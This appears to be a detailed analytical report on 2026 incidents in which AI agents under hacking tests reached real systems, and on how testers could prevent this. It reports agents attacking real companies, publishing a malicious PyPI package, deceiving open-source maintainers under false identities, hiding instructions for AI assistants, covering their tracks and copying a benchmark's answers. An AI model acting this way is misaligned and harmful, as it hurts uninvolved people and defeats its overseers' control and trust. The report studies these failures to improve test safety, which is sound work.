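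Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, 2026, and a fourth on September 9. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four, which involved seven runs and four versions of Claude. Each agent had to retrieve a flag from a made-up target. Anthropic's prompts wrongly stated that the agent had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Each run included roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

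Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the agent spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated application without success. It then came across a real company with almost the same name and attacked its live application instead. The agent downloaded users' email addresses, copied their chat histories and deleted a user's account. The attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding. In three other runs, the agents made the same mistake about the same company. Anthropic reported in July that the agents in the four runs had extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. All four agents recognised that the company was real, but none stopped because of it.

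Claude Mythos 5 was trying to break into a different fictional company when it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. It expected the fictional company to install the package, but fifteen real systems did. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that routinely download new packages and run them in isolation to look for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and the agent used them to enter that vendor's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but the agent was preparing another when the session timed out.

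The damage was limited partly because the package was installed by a scanner, which is built to handle malware. An ordinary programmer's computer might have held passwords for an employer's systems. Anthropic considers this the most worrying of the four incidents as evidence of how a model behaves, although in July it had judged the effects of the Opus 4.7 runs more serious.

An internal research model, which Anthropic thinks is about as capable as Mythos 5, worked on its task as intended until the target machine automatically shut down after 24 hours. The agent scanned about 9,000 other machines looking for it, and mistook some that belonged to unrelated organisations for other competitors' targets in the same exercise. It broke into one company's application, downloaded files and installed a program for controlling the machine remotely. More than 450 actions after the break-ins began, it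 saw a real company's name, decided that the company was out of scope and stopped. This was the only one of the seven runs in which the agent stopped because the target was real, and Anthropic's later replays suggest that it could easily have continued.

The fourth incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The agent accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software stopped the command for ending the task from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a machine that it mistook for part of the exercise, gained administrator access, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its tokens. Anthropic is less concerned about this case because the agent had tried to stop, which is a reasonable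 view of the agent but does not lessen the harm to the machine's owner.

In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outside systems only after it had lost its target or failed to solve the task. In the fourth, Mythos 5 did so without either setback. It reached the internet within about the first 30 of its nearly 1,900 actions and had settled on its plan by the 70th.

In its first report, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the agents wrote that they were in a simulation. In September the company withdrew that assessment and concluded that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that suited their task. By then it had also searched about 481 million transcripts, many from outside its hacking tests, and found no other case as serious. It has notified everyone affected.

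### How the connection came to be open

Irregular usually has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a scenario in which the agent helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get data the employee is not allowed to see. Staff normally check that a fictional company's name does not match a real one, but they missed the match in this scenario because the real domain was little known. The instructions gave the agent the internal addresses of its simulated target, and in most runs it kept to those addresses, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

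The explanations for the open connection are not fully consistent. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Irregular also calls the access unintentional, but argues in the same post that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* quotes an unnamed source who says that the environment had internet access for realism, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If the source is right, Irregular may have built the environment it intended while Anthropic wrote its prompts for a different one, so each company could have checked its own work and found nothing wrong.

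Irregular also traces the problem to a single scenario. This fits the attacks on the company with the unlucky name, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario and the January case came from yet another challenge. Anthropic's account is more convincing on this point because it describes the separate tasks in detail. The fault therefore seems to have been in how Irregular's environments handled internet access, and the unlucky name made it worse in one of them.

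The agents also reached the internet by different routes, which affects how a tester could have found the connection. Opus 4.7's container was connected directly, so the basic check described earlier would have exposed the mistake. The other agents got out through other parts of the exercise. The research model, for example, went through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had internet access. The same check, run from the agent's own machine, would probably have found no connection, and the tester would have wrongly concluded that the environment was sealed.

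An agent in a hacking exercise is encouraged to take over other machines, so the tester has to repeat the check from every machine in the exercise and with every credential planted there. In January, the early version of Opus 4.6 used the same route out that the research model used later, so a thorough check at the start of the year might have prevented at least two of the incidents.

Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Spot checks are unlikely to catch incidents this rare, but they still matter when thousands of simulations are run before each release. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 independent runs have about a 40% chance of including at least one incident. The rate also depends on how often agents had a reason to look outside the simulation. Most stayed with the simulated target, so a low rate does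 not mean that agents usually held back after finding a real one.

Irregular now plans to check its fictional names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Using a domain ending such as .test would be stricter, since internet standards reserve it so that nobody can register names under it, but an agent would probably recognise the ending as a sign of a test. These measures would not have helped with Mythos 5 or the research model, because neither confused two similar names.

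### The same fault at OpenAI and Meta

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet. OpenAI disclosed this on August 4, without naming the model responsible. The case closely resembles that of Opus 4.7. The agent mistook a real website for the fictional company's because the names matched, exploited a basic weakness, and then found and used credentials to operate the site. Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

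According to Irregular, models from several customers attacked the domain with the unlucky name. Opus 4.7 found accounts there with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Models in more than one developer's tests may therefore have broken into the same poorly protected site without its owner's consent. In another case, which Irregular does not attribute to a particular customer, a model moved on to a second site with a similar name and found publicly posted credentials.

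Meta's case became public two days after OpenAI's. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann reported for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered another company's systems and changed something inside them. In a Reuters story carried by Shepparton News, Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in a third-party service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed.

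Much less is known about this case than about Anthropic's. The claim that the model changed the victim's systems comes from one unnamed person. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) presents the model's name as part of Meta's own disclosure, but AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* notes that Meta had not publicly confirmed the name. Meta told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, that it would publish a full account when it had all the facts. Until then, outsiders cannot judge how serious the break-in was or whether the agent recognised that its target was real.

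Irregular argues that the attacks on the real domain reveal little about any particular model, because the site was easy to break into and most leading models could have done it. This is true of the models' abilities but less so of their conduct, since Anthropic's four runs show agents continuing to attack a company they had recognised as real. An independent tester gives a developer a second opinion, but the involvement of three developers shows that one mistake in a shared tester's environment can affect all the developers who use it.

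### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In early August, Frontier Security reported on a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (The Next Web, 2026) explains that Frontier was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox built with AISI's software. AISI did not run the test. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The agent found the benchmark's public files there, including the solutions, and read the answer instead of solving the task.

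Kimi K3's actions meant that its test score no longer measured its skill, but it did not break into anyone's systems. Frontier nevertheless argues that the case is more worrying than the American ones, because anyone can download Kimi K3, while the other companies' models were unreleased or had fewer safeguards than usual. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, concluded that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model".

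That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Copying a solution from a public website takes little hacking skill, and a model with strong safeguards against misuse might have done the same. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that people disagreed about whether the model or the configuration was at fault. Both probably contributed, but the tester could have prevented the problem by blocking one more site. Frontier itself recommends blocking everything by default, allowing only the few connections a task needs, and checking how the agent reached its answer.

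### Why none of these was a sandbox escape

The press often described these cases as escapes. Constantin (2026), in *An AI agent faked identities to plant malware*, wrote of agents breaking out of safety tests, and The Next Web's article on Kimi K3 states that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all escaped. Only OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face case escaped in the strict sense. The agents in Irregular's environments used connections that were already open. Cyber Daily reports that Irregular denied the Meta case involved a "sandbox escape". Irregular has an obvious interest in how people describe its mistakes, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own cases agree with its description.

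Kimi K3 also did not escape its sandbox, even though the sandbox had a working filter, because the agent used the one site the filter allowed.

The least clear case is Mythos 5, which reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise. It makes more sense to treat this as a mistake in the environment, because finding and using credentials is a normal part of such an exercise and Anthropic says its agents went out through an open path. If someone had set up the login to keep agents off the internet, using it would arguably count as getting past a boundary.

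### AISI's open cyber ranges

AISI's evaluation began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. The institute made 122 runs with seven models to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and connected the agents to the internet.

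AISI found 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 occurred in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |
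| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The runs were not independent; if they had been, chance alone would rarely have produced so large a difference. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The one GPT-5.6 Sol run in the table also used access material that another developer's agent had left in public. Most of the 19 actions came from a single run of Mythos 5, so they are not separate incidents. The table is good evidence that Mythos 5 was the main source of trouble in this test, but the percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would go out of scope elsewhere.

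AISI's agents, like OpenAI's, were supposed to work alone but had found a way to exchange information. They used a public website, so AISI had no package store to fix.

### The attempt to get malicious code accepted

The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes and illustrates AISI's technical report on the run. The agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found an open-source project on GitHub that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It then proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. If the maintainers had accepted it, the code could have reached everyone who used the project. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it harms people through software they already trust.

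The agent tried to persuade the maintainers as well as deceive their software. It researched them and wrote to them under several false identities. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its messages. When a member of the public warned that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to pose as someone who had checked the code independently. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name.

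AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute describes the deception as a by-product of trying to finish the task, and says it had never seen an agent target real people in this way. AISI cannot say with confidence when the agent knew it was dealing with real people. In later experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating such people as simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

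GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. In one, it used the leftover access material to look for a way into the simulated range, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the range. The approach did not work, and OpenAI has seen no sign that anyone outside connected to the server. AISI still counted both actions as out of scope because they involved real outside services and the task did not require them.

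### What prevented harm

AISI has found no real-world harm from the incident. A maintainer recognised the proposed code as malicious and refused it, despite the false endorsement. The member of the public who became suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment made for that purpose. The agent briefly had access to it, but not to the person's ordinary computer. On July 28, a security alert about unusual data transfers led AISI to the run. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

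No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, so the incident did not test that layer of containment. The institute admits that the margin of safety was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful. A tired maintainer might have accepted the change, and someone less cautious might have run the code on a work computer.

"No harm" also understates what happened. Two maintainers had to deal with a campaign of false messages, much as Linux maintainers did in the Minnesota experiment. GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and it had to help remove what they had left and notify the users they had contacted. AISI acknowledges some limited real-world effects. These effects were small compared with those of a successful attack on an open-source project, but the people affected had not agreed to take part.

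### AISI's reason for allowing access, and its later view

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they would have the tools a human attacker has. It had accepted the risk of doing this with earlier models, and it says such access was common practice.

This reasoning explains why the agents needed tools, but not why they needed the whole internet. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have given the agents narrower access. Willison was surprised to learn that the agents had no network restrictions, but entirely unsurprised that they attacked real targets when their safety filters were off too. The attacks are easier to call unsurprising in hindsight. Most runs went as planned, and five of the seven models took no out-of-scope action. But OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 had already shown that an agent under test might attack a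 real organisation to finish its task, which would have been a good reason to check the internet access before the evaluation began.

By October the institute had gone further than case-by-case approval of internet access. AISI (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In July, AISI had relied partly on the models' training to keep them within limits, and had not thought it necessary to tell them not to deceive people. Under the new rule, testers treat a model's good behaviour as an extra protection and do not rely on it.

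### The mistake and the decision compared

| | Irregular's environments | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator knew | Anthropic and OpenAI thought the environment was offline | AISI knew the connection was open and had accepted the risk |
| What the agent had been told | It had no internet access; Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where to look | Which networks were in scope and some that were not, but not what it could do on the internet |
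| Who was exposed | Companies with weakly protected systems, and anyone who installed the malicious package | An open-source project's maintainers and users, and other people the agent contacted |
| What would probably have prevented it | Blocking internet access and checking the block from every machine in the exercise | Limiting access to the tools and sites the task required |

AISI's decision is harder to excuse in one respect, because the institute knew about the connection and could have limited it. Anthropic and OpenAI were unaware of the risk and so could not weigh it, though they could have checked. But a deliberate decision is also easier to reconsider, and after three days AISI knew which setting to change. The open route in Irregular's environments lasted for months because the people using them thought it did not exist.

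The agents' instructions also differed. Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems outside it, and Mythos 5 still attacked systems that were out of scope. The comparison is not conclusive, because the tasks were different, AISI's prompt had gaps and some runs had a faulty version of it. But it suggests that listing the targets is not enough to keep an agent in scope when it can reach other systems. Agents also seem able to attack outside systems without being falsely told that the environment is offline, although being told this gives them a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

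The people exposed in the two cases could protect themselves to different degrees. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked lacked several common security measures, and better security might have kept the agent out. The maintainers in AISI's case needed judgement and time to see through a series of lies, and better passwords would not have helped them. An agent that deceives people can also target anyone with a public email address, so a tester cannot predict who its victims will be.

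If Irregular's environments had really been closed to the internet, none of the known break-ins would have happened, and Anthropic agrees that isolation would have been enough. AISI had a harder choice because it wanted the agents to have real tools. It could have met most of that need with a local store that lets agents download software but not publish or send anything. OpenAI's experience in July shows that such a store also needs protection. Using one would also have kept AISI from measuring part of what it wanted to measure, since a human attacker can open accounts, write to people and publish code.

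A cyber range could include imitations of those services. Mythos 5's plans involved publishing a package in one test and changing an open-source project in the other. It could have attempted both without involving strangers if the range had included a simulated package registry and code-sharing site, with people or models playing the maintainers. The tester would learn whether the agent would deceive someone and whether its plan worked on the simulated maintainers. The result would be less certain than one from the real internet, because the agent might recognise the imitation and real maintainers might react differently. But AISI's test could not measure much about real maintainers either, because it reached only one project, by accident, and the institute had to stop it as soon as staff found out.

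## Setting the task, its limits and the model's safeguards

An open connection made most of the 2026 incidents possible, but most agents that had one did not misuse it. An agent's behavior depended partly on the model and partly on the testers' choices: whether the task had a solution, how long the agent could keep trying, what the prompt prohibited and which safeguards were running.

### Tasks that no model has solved

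After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its internal results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks are 22% of the benchmark but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. Others may be too hard for current models, and a stuck agent can't easily tell the difference. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, since agents probably also spent longer on the unsolved tasks. But the gap is so large that getting stuck very likely led agents to the board.

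Anthropic tested the effect of a dead end more directly by giving models hacking exercises on a simulated internet, where the only solution to each exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary testing, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Since none of the tasks had a proper solution, the results can't show how much the dead end added, but they do show that models respond very differently to the same dead end.

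Misconfigured prompts led agents in a number of AISI's runs to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but cautions that this does not fully explain what happened, because in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed for the intended solution and still went beyond the limits. Making every task solvable would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

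Broken tasks can also do damage during training. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model that led the July attack.

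Anthropic makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

To check that a task is solvable, a tester can have someone complete it from the agent's machine, using its account, shortly before the evaluation. AISI has added such checks. They won't help if the target breaks during the run, or if the tester doesn't know whether a solution exists, as in a test on a realistic network with no planted route. In those cases the agent needs a way to stop.

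Anthropic tested an exit option on its internal research model by replaying a run in which the model's target had shut down midway. The company added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a fault had made the task impossible. When the replay began just after the model found its target gone, it quit within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was working out whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. An exit therefore seems to work best before the agent has started on another plan. An agent may also abandon tasks it could have solved, so the tester should count exits separately from failures and check the reasons given.

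### How long the agent keeps trying

OpenAI found that the longer it let agents reason, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow.

Part of this effect would occur even if agents' conduct never got worse, because longer runs give them more chances to leave their task. An agent with a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so at each action would have about a 10% chance of leaving its task within 100 actions and a 63% chance within 1,000. OpenAI reports that conduct did get worse, with agents often turning to less acceptable methods as time went on. But agents also work longest on the hardest tasks, so OpenAI's figures don't separate the effect of time from that of difficulty.

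Anthropic's timelines roughly show what a shorter limit would have prevented. With a limit of 1,000 actions, the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely would have ended about 800 actions before the agent found the real company. Mythos 5 published its malicious package at around action 1,400, so the limit would have prevented that too. But the research model had started breaking into outsiders' systems by action 772, too early for the limit to prevent it.

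Short limits can end runs too early, because strong models can still be solving new tasks after many hours. A better rule might be to pause a run when its target stops responding, or when the agent has made no progress for several hundred actions, and let a person decide whether to continue.

### Limits written into the prompt

Unlike Anthropic's prompts in Irregular's environments, AISI's prompt listed permitted networks and some exclusions. But the exclusions that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce from the agent's notes were all parts of the exercise, such as the agent's own network and a logging server. The prompt did not make clear whether the rest of the internet was off limits, and it encouraged persistence: "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out that an agent with a broad goal and real-world access can find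 and exploit such ambiguities.

Naming a target keeps some models, but not all, from attacking outsiders. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and Opus 5 in 1%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The newer Claude models more often suspected that their conduct was being tested, which may have lowered their rates.

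The best evidence that wording matters comes from experiments in which Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack on a real business, making small additions to the model's input.

| Addition to the transcript | Replays in which the agent used the real site | Replays in which it went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A domain record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
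| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the agent lacked authorisation made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none, since the agent already knew that. This suggests that a clear scope statement would probably have prevented most of the harm in the Opus 4.7 runs. It would also have made the result easier to interpret, because an agent that attacks an outsider after such a statement has disobeyed, while one that was told nothing about scope may have misunderstood.

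Mythos 5 was harder to restrain. In replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, at points where the agent was about to do harm. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

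An agent may take thousands of actions between reading an instruction at the start of a run and needing to apply it. During such a long run, the agent's software periodically replaces the full record with a summary that the model writes, and the model continues from that summary. If the summary drops or distorts a limit, that limit no longer restrains the agent. In AISI's most serious run, the summary described real people as "personas".

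An agent may break a limit even when the limit is still in its context. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to that summary saying that the maintainers were real and that the agent must not attack them. In simulated continuations, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The rest of the summary still contained the plan of attack, which conflicted with the new section, and testers would normally put such a rule in the prompt. But agents on long tasks often work from old notes that conflict with their instructions.

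A barrier avoids these weaknesses because it works whether or not the agent remembers it, interprets it correctly or agrees with it. A network rule against outside addresses blocks the same request at the two-thousandth action as at the tenth. Barriers can still have flaws, as OpenAI's package store did, and they can't enforce every limit. A network rule can block an email server, but if the exercise needs email, the tester has to rely on an instruction not to deceive the people the agent writes to. A tester should therefore use barriers for anything that could hurt an outsider, and instructions for the rest.

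### Tests with the safeguards off

A tester can't simply leave the misuse filters on, as Anthropic found when it later ran the filters from three of its released models on the transcripts of its three main incidents. Each filter would have stopped every run within the first 7,000 tokens, while the model was still reading its instructions, because the prompt described an offensive hacking exercise.

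The upper limit of a model's ability matters because filters can fail, and a criminal may get around them or steal the model. A run without filters realistically tests what that criminal would have, but it doesn't closely match what an ordinary customer would see.

Testers often remove more than the misuse filters. In July, OpenAI's agents also ran without the instructions that its products give a model about staying within limits, and without a system that reviews risky actions before they happen. These safeguards restrain the agent more than the customer. A tester could in principle keep them on during a hacking test, as long as the reviewer allowed attacks on the named targets, but Anthropic says its own action reviewer flags too much to be useful in such tests.

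After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models compromised systems outside the task during ExploitGym runs. Using the software and instructions from Codex, its coding product, could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simple prompts it uses for research models. The company calls this result preliminary. The number of remaining incidents would still depend on the starting rate. If 20% of agents misbehaved with the simple prompts, a fall to 1% of that rate would leave 0.2%, or about 20 agents in a test of 10,000. OpenAI also found that the reviewing system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run it checked.

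Anthropic's equivalent reviewer, the auto mode in its coding product Claude Code, had more mixed results. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action and was blocked again. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, so Anthropic thinks neither attack could have continued without the user's knowledge.

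With the research model, auto mode would have blocked only 7% of actions. Anthropic suggests that the run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the reviewer has instructions not to block. A reviewer with no list of permitted targets can't easily tell an attack on a practice machine from an attack on a stranger's machine, so a clear scope statement would probably help both the reviewer and the agent.

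### What the incidents say about released products

AISI and OpenAI both point out that they tested the models under conditions that do not reflect the public products. It is reasonable to conclude that the incidents are weak evidence of how often deployed agents would behave this way. Few customers set an agent an unsolvable hacking task and leave it running for a day, and the filters would stop most who tried.

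But safeguards restrain a model without changing what it tends to do when they are absent. Anthropic also gave its models simulated software and data tasks, with no hacking involved, that they could complete only by crossing a sandbox boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A filter for hacking requests has little to detect at the start of such a task. Anthropic still thinks behaviour like that in the incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, but admits it doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke it arise there.

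Agents also run outside released products, sometimes with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says its own research often runs without product safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Kimi K3 can decide which safeguards to add, if any.

The evidence that safeguards would have worked comes from the companies that sell them, which ran the checks after the incidents on cases they already understood. It suggests that a released product is much safer than the agents in these tests, but it is weaker evidence that the product would be safe in an untested situation. A developer could learn more by running each hacking evaluation twice in the same sealed environment, once with safeguards off to measure ability and once with the full product set-up to measure conduct, and could publish both results.

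### A poor task statement and a better one

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an agent searches untidy records. The tester invents the Fernhollow Museum and builds a practice catalogue with some deliberate errors. The agent must find which drawer holds a missing map. The table compares two ways of writing the task.

| Poor statement | Better statement | What the change helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
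| Find the drawer that holds the Fernhollow Museum's river map. | The museum is invented. Find the drawer number using the records on the machine named "catalogue". | A search for a real museum with a similar name |
| No limits given | Use only the machines "catalogue" and "archive". Everything else is off limits, even if you can reach it. | The assumption that anything within reach is part of the exercise |
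| Use any method you can. | Search and compare the records. Do not contact anyone, open accounts, publish anything or use a password you were not given. | Deception of real people, and use of passwords that strangers have left exposed |
| Don't give up. | If a record is missing or a machine stops responding, use the stop command and give your reason. You will lose no marks. | A search for other ways to finish a broken task |
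| You have no internet access. | If you find a connection to any other system, do not use it. Stop and report it. | The conclusion that a real website must be simulated because the prompt ruled out a real one |
| No time limit | You have 200 actions. | Hours of increasingly risky attempts by a stuck agent |

The better statement still needs checks and safeguards outside the prompt. Before the first run, a colleague should find the drawer using only the two machines, and the tester should confirm that the stop command works and that the network blocks everything else. The agent's software should copy the limits word for word into every new summary, so that they don't depend on how the model summarizes them.

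With explicit limits in the prompt, the exercise can test how well the agent searches records, but it reveals little about whether the agent would leave strangers alone without being told. To study that, the tester could remove some of the limits from the prompt and keep the network block in place. The tester would also have to remove the sentence saying that the museum is invented, since it gives the agent less reason to be careful.

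## Whether agents behave differently when they think a test is simulated

Telling an agent that the Fernhollow Museum is invented does harm only when the agent reaches something real and keeps treating it as part of the exercise. Several agents did this in 2026. One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on the real PyPI while writing that it was in a simulation.

People who test conduct have usually worried that an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work, which makes a clean record weak evidence. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers designed that software to do so, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

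Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or says, that someone is testing it. This term is too broad for hacking exercises, where the prompt already tells the agent that it is in a competition. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore looked in what agents wrote for two more specific suspicions, that the systems or people the agent reaches are fake, which they call simulation awareness, and that the testers are really judging its conduct. Agents that think their targets are fake seem more willing to do harm, while agents that suspect a test of conduct seem less willing. Both suspicions can appear in the same run.

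### How researchers replay a run

A transcript records what an agent did once, but not how likely the agent was to do it or which evidence mattered. To find out, Anthropic used a method called resampling in its first assessment of the Irregular incidents, published in September 2026.

The researchers choose a point in the transcript and keep everything before it, except for one item that they change, such as the output of the last command. They then let the agent continue. In longer replays, another model generates the tool outputs, so nothing reaches the internet. A grading model records whether the agent still takes the harmful action. The researchers repeat this many times with and without the change and compare the rates.

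They also paused transcripts at many points to ask the model questions, such as whether its actions might affect real people. The answers are useful, but Anthropic found that they changed with the wording of the question.

Replays have other weaknesses. The imitated replies may be unconvincing, and the transcript already contains whatever the agent did wrong before the chosen point, which may make the model more likely to continue. The researchers could not check every grade by hand, so Anthropic puts more trust in differences between conditions than in any single rate. A thousand replays of one transcript provide a lot of evidence about that situation but little about others.

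### What made Anthropic's models stop

Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package at around action 67. Anthropic replayed that moment with stronger evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%.

A plain one-line statement in the previous output that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica worked much better. With that line present, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

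Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real when it saw that evidence in isolation. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the agent had clearly labelled only about 1% of the outputs as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the rest. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the agent had read a prompt saying that it had no internet access and the copies had not. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, while the agent would have had to raise the question itself.

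The false prompt can't explain why Mythos 5's answers changed over the run, since the prompt stayed the same. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15%. It was near zero when the agent published the package, although the agent had by then seen many more signs that the internet was real. The agent was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when it was told that no operator would read the answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down in only 7%.

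After losing its target, the internal research model spent roughly 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. The evidence was mixed, since some replies came back implausibly fast. But a fresh copy of the model judged that 66% of the evidence indicated a real internet, while the agent had put the share at 31% during the run. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

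This was the agent that stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When replayed from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 57% chance of continuing for another hundred actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the company with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

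Opus 4.7 went out of scope even though it said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company. In 75%, it said that it was authorised to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had given that authorisation, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted, but it had questioned its permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but 87% of its written reasoning treated its targets as part of the exercise. Convincing an agent that its environment is real would therefore not be enough to keep it in scope, because it may still assume that the owners of the real systems have agreed to take part.

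### AISI's replays with a real maintainer

AISI investigated the run in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point just before the agent submitted the code. They produced the kind of summary that agents work from on long tasks and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, that the agent was on the public internet, and that the attack would have real consequences.

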